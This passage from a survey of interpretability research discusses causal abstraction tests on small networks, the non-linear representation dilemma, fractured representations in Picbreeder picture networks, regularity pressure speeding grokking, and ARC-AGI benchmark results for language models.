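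For example, if the base is (1, 0) and the source is (1, 1), copying h2 changes the hidden layer from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to −1. In the algorithm, "both" becomes true and the answer changes from yes to no, so the network and the algorithm agree. Since h1 can only be 0, 1 or 2 and h2 can only be 0 or 1, six combinations cover every possible swap.

| h1 ("either") | h2 ("both") | Algorithm's answer | Output of A |
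|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false) | 0 (false) | no | 0 |
| 1 (true) | 0 (false) | yes | 1 |
| 2 (true) | 0 (false) | yes | 2 |
| 0 (false) | 1 (true) | no | −2 |
| 1 (true) | 1 (true) | no | −1 |
| 2 (true) | 1 (true) | no | 0 |

Accuracy is 100%. The third, fourth and fifth rows never occur without a swap, so ordinary use of the network couldn't have tested them.

The values 1 and 2 for h1 both count as "either", but without the cut-off at 0.5 they would produce different outputs when h2 is 0. The map would then break what Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, two detailed states can share one higher-level value only if they have the same effects. Total cholesterol breaks the condition because one kind of cholesterol lowers the rate of heart disease and the other raises it, so raising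 total cholesterol has no definite effect. To handle such cases, Xia and Bareinboim treat the higher-level value as a set of possible detailed states, each with a probability.

The description "either, but not both" fails for network B because the hidden layer is (0, 0) whether neither input is on or both are. If the base is (1, 0), swapping in the value of "both" from the source (1, 1) should change the answer to no, while swapping it in from (0, 0) should leave the answer as yes. But the two sources give identical hidden activations, so the network's output is the same after either swap and must be wrong for one of them. Whatever map is used, at most 11 of the 16 pairs of base and source can come out right when "both" is swapped.

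A different algorithm is true of B. It checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is on, and answers yes if either is the case. This algorithm passes every swap in B but fails in A, because A's hidden layer doesn't record which input is on. So the test can distinguish two networks that give the same answers for all four combinations of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to networks that classify how two sentences are related, such as whether one contradicts the other. BERT, a transformer, classified 88% of new pairs correctly. Swaps showed that it partly followed a procedure that compares matching phrases first and then combines the results. An older recurrent network classified 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

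### Variables spread over many units

If a network spreads a variable over many units, no assignment of whole units to variables will work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that answers yes if both its inputs are on. Its hidden units, with rounded weights, are

- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
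- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

and it answers yes if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. Suppose the algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks that both are on, and the map reads h1 as the first variable and h2 as the second. Copy h1 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). Both variables are now true, so the answer should be yes, but h1 + h2 is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network answers no.

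The map is wrong because it pairs x1 with h1 alone, while x1 equals the mixture 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2. Similarly, x2 equals 0.94·h2 − 0.34·h1. If the researcher swaps the first mixture instead of h1, the hidden layer takes exactly the values it has for the input (1, 1), and the network outputs yes.

Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for such mixtures automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only the map, a rotation, so that as many swaps as possible give the result the algorithm predicts. They used it on the harder matching task, in which a network decides whether two pairs are both matched or both mismatched. The table gives the best results for the first of the network's three layers; chance is about 50%.

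| Algorithm | Whole units | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check each pair, then compare the results | 73% | 100% |
| Check the first pair, then do the rest in one step | 64% | 99% |
| Store the first object, then do the rest in one step | 50% | 52% |

These figures come from the same swaps that the search used to find the rotation, which could make the results look better than they are, but a later replication found a similar pattern on new swaps.

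Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the part that stood for "the first pair matches" merely stored the two objects for later layers to compare. They searched inside that part for the first object and scored only 51%, so the network had already made the comparison.

The same check had the opposite result in BERT. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by only one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. In every swap, one part of BERT behaved as if it stored whether the first word implies the second. But this part could be split almost perfectly into two smaller ones, each storing one of the words. So even a perfect score didn't show that BERT had worked out the relation by that point.

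Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks, which have random weights and can't do the matching task. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a larger layer gives the search more random structure to fit.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

The definition of causal abstraction allows any map that can be reversed, not only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the test empty. If there is no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

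- It is possible to list all the inputs, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, a property called injectivity.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

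In the proof, the map itself calculates the algorithm's answer. Injectivity means that the activations identify the input the network received, so the map can translate them into a code in which every number identifies that input. After a swap, the code is a mixture that may match no single input, but it still identifies both the base and the source, which is enough to calculate the algorithm's answer. The map then translates the mixture back into activations that make the network give this answer.

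Some algorithms fail in networks A and B under any map because neither network's hidden layer is injective. Another XOR network behaves like B but has hidden units that copy x1 and x2. Its hidden layer takes a different value for each of the four inputs, namely (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so some map makes "either, but not both" true of it. For instance, swapping "both" from (1, 1) into (1, 0) should change the answer to no. The map can send this swap to (0, 1, 0), which no input produces and which gives an output of −1. A table with an entry for each mixture is enough to define the map.

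Injectivity is a reasonable assumption for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights are almost certainly injective, if one ignores rounding.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so they also trained maps to see whether training could find one. With rotations, accuracy on the matching task was much lower in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show that the variables were in the first layer. With more powerful maps, both algorithms that check pairs scored nearly 100% in every layer. Even in an untrained network, the algorithm that checks both pairs scored above 80%. The algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50%, probably because the maps were still not powerful enough.

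Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models. In one example of the task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the maps themselves must be supplying the ability to do it. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to networks that do the task.

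Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but they have no principled way to decide how powerful a non-linear map they should allow.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar problem. They argued that if an object runs a program whenever its states can be matched to the program's steps, then almost anything runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because interchange interventions already test causal relations.

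### Ways to limit the map

The simplest limit is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports this. As a Pythia model with 410 million weights learned the names task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, whereas the most powerful maps were nearly perfect from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps.

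Linear maps can handle some curved representations. For example, a circle of weekdays lies in a plane, and a rotation can pick out that plane. But linear maps fail on some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so a single direction can hold the same symbol at several positions.

Linear maps can also seem to find variables that a network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman and has no effect. Suppose this unit is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". A second unit makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive, and it is −1 for both words. The states for "man" and "woman" are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). A linear map can treat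 the diagonal direction (1, 1) as one variable. Copying that variable from "woman" to "man" adds 3 to each number and gives (0, 2), so the verb becomes plural. Gender now seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses it for that.

They found what looks like a real case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Earlier researchers had suggested that the model might have a variable for carrying the 1. If so, swapping "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions could. When the researchers removed those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, so it hardly seems to need them. This isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the direction that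 separated sums with and without a carry was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could be lined up for a variable the model does use, which is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

Another approach is to penalise complexity, so that a more powerful map is preferred only if it improves accuracy enough. Researchers tried similar approaches with probes but never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three partial safeguards: keep the parts for different variables separate, penalise maps that hide causal influences, and change several variables at once. It acknowledges that a sufficiently complex map can still pass.

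A test on new kinds of input is probably the most useful safeguard. The powerful maps for Pythia worked on new sentences, but failed when those sentences contained names that weren't in the maps' training data. A map that works like a table would fail this way because it has no entries for new names.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses this point to answer the dilemma. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but argues that few of these algorithms explain anything. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are both matched or both mismatched. If the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, they should also succeed with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. An algorithm is a good explanation if it supports predictions like this, and a map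 is more likely to support them if it uses parts that the network itself uses.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even with a sensible map, more than one algorithm can fit a network. In network A, "count the inputs that are on and answer yes if the count is 1" also passes every swap, if the whole hidden layer stands for the count. So does "work out the answer, then report it". Both are compatible with "either, but not both" and differ from it only in detail.

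Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Two researchers could therefore report perfect scores for different explanations of the same behaviour, and more swaps of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation was better.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without having to choose a particular one. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task, then measures how easily a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If each network is as close to the other as to its own variants, the two probably share an algorithm,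 and the score, called congruity, is near 1. If each is clearly closer to its own variants, the score is near 0.

The method was tested on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test used six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, with 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

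Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on a version of the names task. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different mechanisms for it. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The method can't replace those studies, because they were used to decide which parts of each model could safely be changed. It also compares activations linearly, so the dilemma about maps still applies.

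### Claims that a network "has" an abstraction

In the algorithmic sense, the claim "this network has an abstraction" is incomplete unless it specifies the algorithm, the kind of map and the range of inputs. Readers also need to know how rival algorithms score with the same kind of map, and how well the same search does on an untrained network. The matching task provides good evidence by these standards, because the map was a rotation, one rival algorithm scored only 52%, and small untrained networks stayed at chance. The perfect scores for powerful maps on Pythia are very weak evidence, because untrained models got them too.

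The choice of map also affects the older debate about symbols. Newell and Simon predicted that analysis would show any generally intelligent system to be a symbol system. This prediction is trivial unless the allowed maps are limited, because with an unrestricted map researchers can find the variables of a symbolic program in almost any network that gives the right answers.

This problem applies less to Yang and colleagues' evidence for symbol abstraction heads in Llama, because they copied activations directly instead of training a map. But a different algorithm might still explain the same results.

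Claims that a network *lacks* an abstraction also vary in strength. If a linear map fails to recover a variable, the network may still store it in another form. A stronger claim is that a layer has lost the information, in which case no map can recover the variable from that layer.

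## Does internal organisation matter if the outputs are the same?

The XOR networks A and B compute the same answers in different ways. If two networks gave the same output for every possible input and nobody changed them, their internal differences could never affect what they do. But tests cover only some inputs, and developers often keep training a network after it has learned one task. A tidy internal structure might help a network handle untested inputs and learn from further training. Whether people need to be able to understand that structure is a separate question.

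Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make the first claim in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They argue against "representational optimism", the assumption that a network that performs better must also have better internal representations.

### Networks that draw one picture

Each network in the comparison draws a single picture, one pixel at a time. It receives a pixel's coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Every hidden unit also has an activation at each pixel, so a researcher can draw each unit's activations as a picture. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels requires only 65,536 inputs, so these pictures can show each unit's activation on every input.

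Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked. The program then made offspring by randomly altering the networks behind those pictures, which included changing weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed from. Nobody set a target, but over many generations visitors found a skull, a butterfly, an apple and thousands of other images.

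Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same calculation. They then trained a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to copy the skull using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked identical.

The hidden units of the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The copy's hidden units show irregular patterns, and the left and right sides match only in the final output. The butterfly and the apple gave similar results, as did copies that used only ReLU units.

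### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is *fractured* if the network stores one regularity in separate pieces, and *entangled* if it ties together things that should vary independently. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent things apart.

Fracture can occur even in a network that draws a single row of pixels. Suppose x runs from −1 at the left to 1 at the right, and the brightness should equal the distance from the middle. A unified network can have one hidden unit, |x|, with an output weight of 1. A fractured network can have two, max(0, x) for the right half and max(0, −x) for the left, each with an output weight of 1. Both networks draw the same row, but to learn a row twice as bright, the first can double its one output weight, while the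 second has to learn the same change twice because each of its output weights affects only half the row.

As an example of entanglement, suppose a face's eyes are u + v wide and its mouth is u − v wide. If u is 3 and v is 1, the eyes are 4 wide and the mouth is 2. Raising u to 4 widens the eyes to 5 but also widens the mouth to 3. To change only the eyes, training has to adjust u and v together.

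### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues tested the picture networks in the same way, by gradually changing one weight at a time and watching how the picture changed. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the gradient-trained skull network, changing a weight distorted the image and almost always broke its symmetry. In the gradient-trained apple network, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The published pictures show the most favourable examples from each network, but the full set is public.

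Single weights may be the wrong thing to vary, since a rotation can hide a tidy structure. In the row of pixels, the two fractured units add up to |x|, so a rotation would turn them into one unit proportional to |x| and another proportional to x. The second would have a weight of zero, so the fractured network would look almost unified.

Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They redrew the copy's activations along the directions in which the activations varied most, but this made them look only slightly more organised. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, while the copy still became distorted.

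This doesn't rule out a special rotation in which the copy would look tidy. In the row of pixels, such a rotation exists, yet most random changes to the two weights still make the halves unequal, which no change to the unified network's one weight can do. Random sweeps therefore measure how easily a network loses a regularity when its weights change. They also help to separate tidiness from readability, because changing the evolved skull along a random mixture of units still produced a sensible skull, even though such a mixture has no obvious name.

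Kumar and colleagues expect fracture and entanglement to cause three problems in larger models. Generalisation would suffer because the network applies a rule in some cases and misses it in others. Creativity would suffer because variations on what the network has learned break the regularities that made the original good. Continual learning, which means adding new skills without losing old ones, would become harder because each change disturbs unrelated things.

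The sweeps make these disadvantages plausible but don't measure them. Both networks drew every pixel correctly, and there were no new inputs to test which one generalises better. The sweeps also don't show how many steps either network would need to learn a second picture. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who co-wrote the paper, have a forthcoming report on whether unified factored representations protect a network from forgetting.

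### Whether history explains the difference

Symmetry appeared in the skull network's ancestors long before anything like a skull, followed by a rough face with eyes and a mouth, and later networks inherited both. The gradient-trained copy was trained directly on the finished skull. Kumar and colleagues think the order in which features are learned matters, and they worry about language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model that needs arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly might develop a separate, makeshift version of arithmetic.

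The two skull networks differ in more than whether they had a target, however. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, and people chose which ones survived. The targets also came from Picbreeder, so a small, tidy network could draw each of them, which may not be true of a photograph. One earlier experiment points to the lack of a target as a cause. When Woolley and Stanley ran the same kind of evolution in 2011 with a fixed picture as its goal, the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. That suggests fracture, although a larger network isn't necessarily fractured.

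Human taste may not be essential. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models that can interpret images. Changing the weights of a skull-drawing network bred this way altered the picture fairly smoothly, and the results still mostly looked like skulls. But the network had no neat controls for features such as the mouth or eyes. It was less fractured than the gradient-trained copy but not as well factored as the original.

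A network's wiring also affects its internal organisation. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomised the weights of its connections and trained it by gradient descent. Many of its units became symmetrical. This only slightly weakens the case that a network's history shapes its organisation, because evolution had produced the wiring.

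Do and colleagues' second experiment is stronger because its network didn't start with wiring copied from another network. They trained a densely connected network, removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retrained the rest and repeated the process. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units were more regular. They then changed each weight slightly and used an AI model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. No weight passed this test in networks trimmed by three standard methods of removing weights. Some passed with the new method, but even the best training never matched the original evolved solution. The test is rough, because a weight can pass simply by having little effect on the picture.

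The score also depended on depth. For each picture, it peaked at a certain number of layers and was lower in both shallower and deeper networks. Do and colleagues argue that as layers get wider, tidy solutions make up a smaller share of all the solutions that fit, so training is less likely to find one. Li and Webb's results for the ABA task are consistent with this, since their small network found a general rule sooner than their large one when the vocabulary was small.

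So gradient descent can produce at least partly tidy networks, and the path through earlier pictures is probably not the whole explanation. Varying the order of learning while keeping the wiring, size and final picture fixed would test the role of history more directly, but nobody has done this yet.

### Rewarding regular activations

If gradient descent can find tidy solutions but usually doesn't, an extra term in the training error might help. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, published such a method in November 2026, with Lehman and Stanley among the authors. They add a second network, the unified factored organiser, which tries to compress the first network's activations and rebuild them. The main network then trains to reduce

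total error = task error + λ × rebuilding error

where λ sets how much regularity counts. A repeating or symmetrical pattern is easier to compress than an irregular one, so the second term favours regular activations. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The program collects activations and rescales them to a standard average and spread. Otherwise the main network could reduce the rebuilding error just by making its activations smaller.
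2. The organiser squeezes them through a bottleneck, often of only two numbers, and tries to rebuild the originals.
3. The program adjusts the main network to reduce the total error, while the organiser stays fixed.
4. It then adjusts the organiser, using only the activations that the organiser already rebuilds best.

The last step stops the organiser from learning to accommodate irregular activations. If it did learn to, the main network would no longer be under pressure to change them. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is usually used to describe a trained network without changing it.

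Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw Picbreeder's butterfly. With the organiser, more of the hidden units were symmetrical or showed the butterfly's main shape. The results varied with the random starting weights. Even the successful networks drew the small body slightly less accurately, and some unsuccessful ones drew the whole butterfly badly.

It is less clear whether these networks were unified and factored. In one version, many units showed nearly the same regular pattern, and storing the same thing repeatedly is part of what "fractured" means. Compression also doesn't guarantee separate controls. Kumar and colleagues had noted that the most compact description of a single skull might include no way to make it wink. The butterfly experiment therefore shows that an organiser can make units look more regular, but it doesn't show whether this makes the network easier to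 change.

### Grokking

In a second experiment, Sheppard and colleagues measured how quickly a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97, in which x ÷ y is the number z from 0 to 96 for which z × y leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They trained the transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the other half.

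Small transformers often learn this task in two stages. In one run without an organiser, the network solved the training problems within 1,000 steps but got almost none of the test problems right for tens of thousands more. After about 79,000 steps, it solved at least 99% of the test problems. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking". The test scores rise suddenly, but regular patterns in the activations develop gradually beforehand.

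Weight decay is a common way to speed up grokking. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so only weights that training keeps building back up stay large. The table gives the median number of steps to grok over eight runs, with and without weight decay. The organiser compressed the values of either hidden units or the attention that heads give to tokens, taking either one component across many problems or a whole layer for one problem.

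| What the organiser compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no organiser) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| One attention link across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs grokked) |
| A layer's attention for one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| One hidden unit across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs) | too few runs grokked (1 of 8) |
| A layer's hidden units for one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

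The fastest version needed about 12 times fewer transformer steps with weight decay and 114 times fewer without it. These figures exclude the extra computation for the organiser. The researchers found the organiser's settings by trial and error, so a new task might need another search.

In comparison runs, an organiser with random weights that never changed also reduced the median, to 33,000 steps for a layer's attention and 41,000 for a layer's hidden units. So part of the benefit comes from forcing activations to vary in only a few ways, which requires no learned model of what is regular. Organisers that learned from the best-rebuilt activations were faster still, and they beat those that learned from all activations in every matched comparison that used weight decay.

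This is good evidence that pressure towards regular activations can make a network generalise sooner. But all eight ordinary runs on this task also grokked, with and without weight decay, though they took much longer. The experiment therefore gives more support to the claim that tidy structure helps learning than to the claim that gradient descent gets stuck without help.

It doesn't support the claim that people must be able to read the structure, because the only reader was another network. Sheppard and colleagues say that representations people can't interpret aren't necessarily bad, and may be alien but of high quality. They also suggest that, in some conditions, being easy to interpret could be a sign of good structure. If so, researchers could use interpretability as a clue to good structure, even though intelligence wouldn't require it.

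### From small networks to language models

Kumar and colleagues compare a picture to the entire behaviour of a language model, with each pixel standing for one input and its output. The analogy is seriously flawed because the picture network trains on every input it will ever receive, so it loses nothing by storing the two sides of a skull separately. A language model encounters the same regularity in many forms and must handle text it hasn't seen, which makes training more likely to favour shared solutions. The Platonic representation hypothesis relies on a similar argument, that fewer representations work for all the tasks as the number of tasks grows.

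Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured network, and propose training one on two skulls, then four, then many more. Do and colleagues tried a small version of this by training one network on pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and the clear units disappeared. But those pictures have much less in common than a thousand skulls would. Li and Webb's networks became more general when trained on more varied examples of a single rule.

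The evidence from large models comes mostly from their outputs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. In 2025, ChatGPT's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Kumar and colleagues read such cases as signs that a model has separate procedures for what should be one skill. The cases could also reflect a general procedure that gets poor information about unfamiliar animals, and we can't tell which from the outputs alone. The local rules inside the Othello network are better evidence of fracture because researchers found them in the network's computation.

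Later models don't make GPT-3's counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues say this could mean that the skill has become unified, or that more data has covered the gaps while leaving the fractures in place. That is fair, since the gradient-trained skull has no visible gaps either. But if mistakes count as evidence for fracture and their disappearance doesn't count against it, researchers can't use behaviour to test the hypothesis. They would need a measure of fracture inside large models, and Sheppard and colleagues agree that better measures are needed.

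Kumar and colleagues also see signs of good organisation, such as the smooth curves that represent days and colours in language models. But they cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They suggest that models have unified representations of subjects with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data is scarce. If that is right, fracturing would be worst in new research, where they most want models to be creative.

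Nobody has tested the organiser on a large language model. The current versions depend on sequences of fixed length in which each position always has the same role, such as holding the divisor in a division problem. Positions in ordinary text have no fixed roles. The version that compresses one component across problems also needs a place for every possible input, which is practical for 9,312 problems but not for language. It is also unknown whether organisers would improve continual learning or creativity.

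### Fractured understanding

Freeborn uses "fractured" for a milder diagnosis. In Freeborn's account, a system understands some property of a target if its internal model tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the target and supports reliable predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, from none in a system that only memorises its examples to a great deal in one whose compact model works in many conditions.

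According to the fractured understanding hypothesis, deep learning systems often understand things in this sense, but their understanding isn't organised like an ideal scientific theory. Their internal variables don't correspond to the natural variables of the target, they don't explicitly derive complicated facts from simpler ones, and they rely on many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles.

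One of Freeborn's examples is a network that learned the shape of an artificial landscape. The landscape comes from a formula with three terms, which produce gentle ripples, a central hill and a crater. The network has two hidden layers of 24 ReLU units and trained on 262,144 points. It reproduced the landscape closely by joining many small flat pieces.

The network has about 700 constants, far fewer than there are training points, so it has captured a real pattern instead of storing each point. But the formula has a single number for the height of the hill, and halving it lowers the hill without changing the ripples or crater. Training didn't require the network to have such a number, only to output the right heights, which it can do with a patchwork of flat pieces.

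A program that adjusted the landscape automatically would also benefit from having one number that controls the hill, even if nobody knew which number it was. So the formula's advantage here doesn't depend on people being able to read it. Readability matters when a person wants to make or check the change.

This diagnosis fits the gradient-trained skull better than Kumar and colleagues' word "imposter", because the copy contains an accurate model of the picture, though one that is hard to build on. Freeborn doesn't extend the hypothesis directly to language models, because they raise two questions that need different evidence: whether a model understands language, and whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world that language describes.

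## What general ability in current models shows

The networks that researchers understand best are small, and none of them is generally intelligent. Large language models come much closer, although nobody designed symbols into their hidden layers. If they can learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, general intelligence doesn't need parts whose meanings a designer assigned. But training may have produced symbols that nobody designed, so researchers can't tell whether general intelligence needs symbols from test scores alone, without evidence from inside the models.

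### Grid puzzles

In 2019 Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, of how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use ideas that people understand without schooling, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle is different, so memorising old ones shouldn't help.

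Progress was slow at first. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through huge numbers of short programs, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests. The best entry in 2024 scored 53.5%, using networks that kept training while they worked on the test. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the original. By November 2026, the best models had scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second, according to the foundation's leaderboard, *Results*.

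These scores probably overstate how well the models can solve unfamiliar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Models receive each grid as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the colour code.

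*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves the puzzles unchanged. Over two runs, GPT-5.2's average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the first test and from 23% to 15% on the second. A mechanism that treated digits and other symbols alike would have scored the same on both versions, so GPT-5.2's skill was partly tied to the digits. Current models are several generations newer and may not have this weakness.

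### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues also examined whether models get the right answer for the right reason. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each model had to produce a grid and state its rule in words. The researchers judged whether the rule was the intended one, a different rule that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

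In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the code number of their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
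| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The comparison with people is rough because people saw pictures while the models saw digits, and because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. A model's stated rule may also differ from what it computed, although the rule and the grid agreed in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

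Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. When o3 was given pictures instead of digits, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

An unintended rule isn't evidence that a model lacks abstractions. "Sort by size, then by colour code" has variables and applies to any set of shapes, so a classicist should count it as an abstraction. The study is better evidence against the idea that networks naturally learn human concepts, at least when their input is a table of digits.

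*ConceptARC at Scale* tested consistency with 1,600 new puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Someone who understood a puzzle's rule would rarely solve some of its grids and fail others, apart from slips. A much smaller network, trained from scratch on the same three examples per puzzle, solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it solved all ten in 58%, more than any language model in the study. The smaller network could therefore represent many of the rules but needed far more examples than a person would, which is the weakness Chollet attributes to deep learning.

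The same study found shared abstractions in Qwen's activations, but the effect was moderate. At the peak, a puzzle's activations were closer to those of another puzzle with the same action than to those of one with a different action in 73.4% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The figure fell only to 71.6% when the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike. They didn't change these activations to see whether the answers changed too, so the results show that the model carries information about the action, but not whether it uses that information.

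Another test, *PotARCin* (2026), treats each puzzle as a small skill with several uses, such as producing the right grid and writing the rule as a runnable program. A solver that has really learned the rule should be able to do both.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions on what the controls do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and each has several levels that combine what the player learned earlier. The designers also checked that the games differ from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

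The foundation defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. It measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes in the game. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level comes from the median of those who completed it. The score for a completed level is

level score = (baseline actions / player's actions)²

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking five times as many earns 4%, at which point the run stops. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, with weights from 1 to 5, and a player matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never completes the fifth. The score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%.

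People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, since the designers kept only those that at least two of the ten testers completed. In March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September 2026, the test was nearly solved.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
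|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
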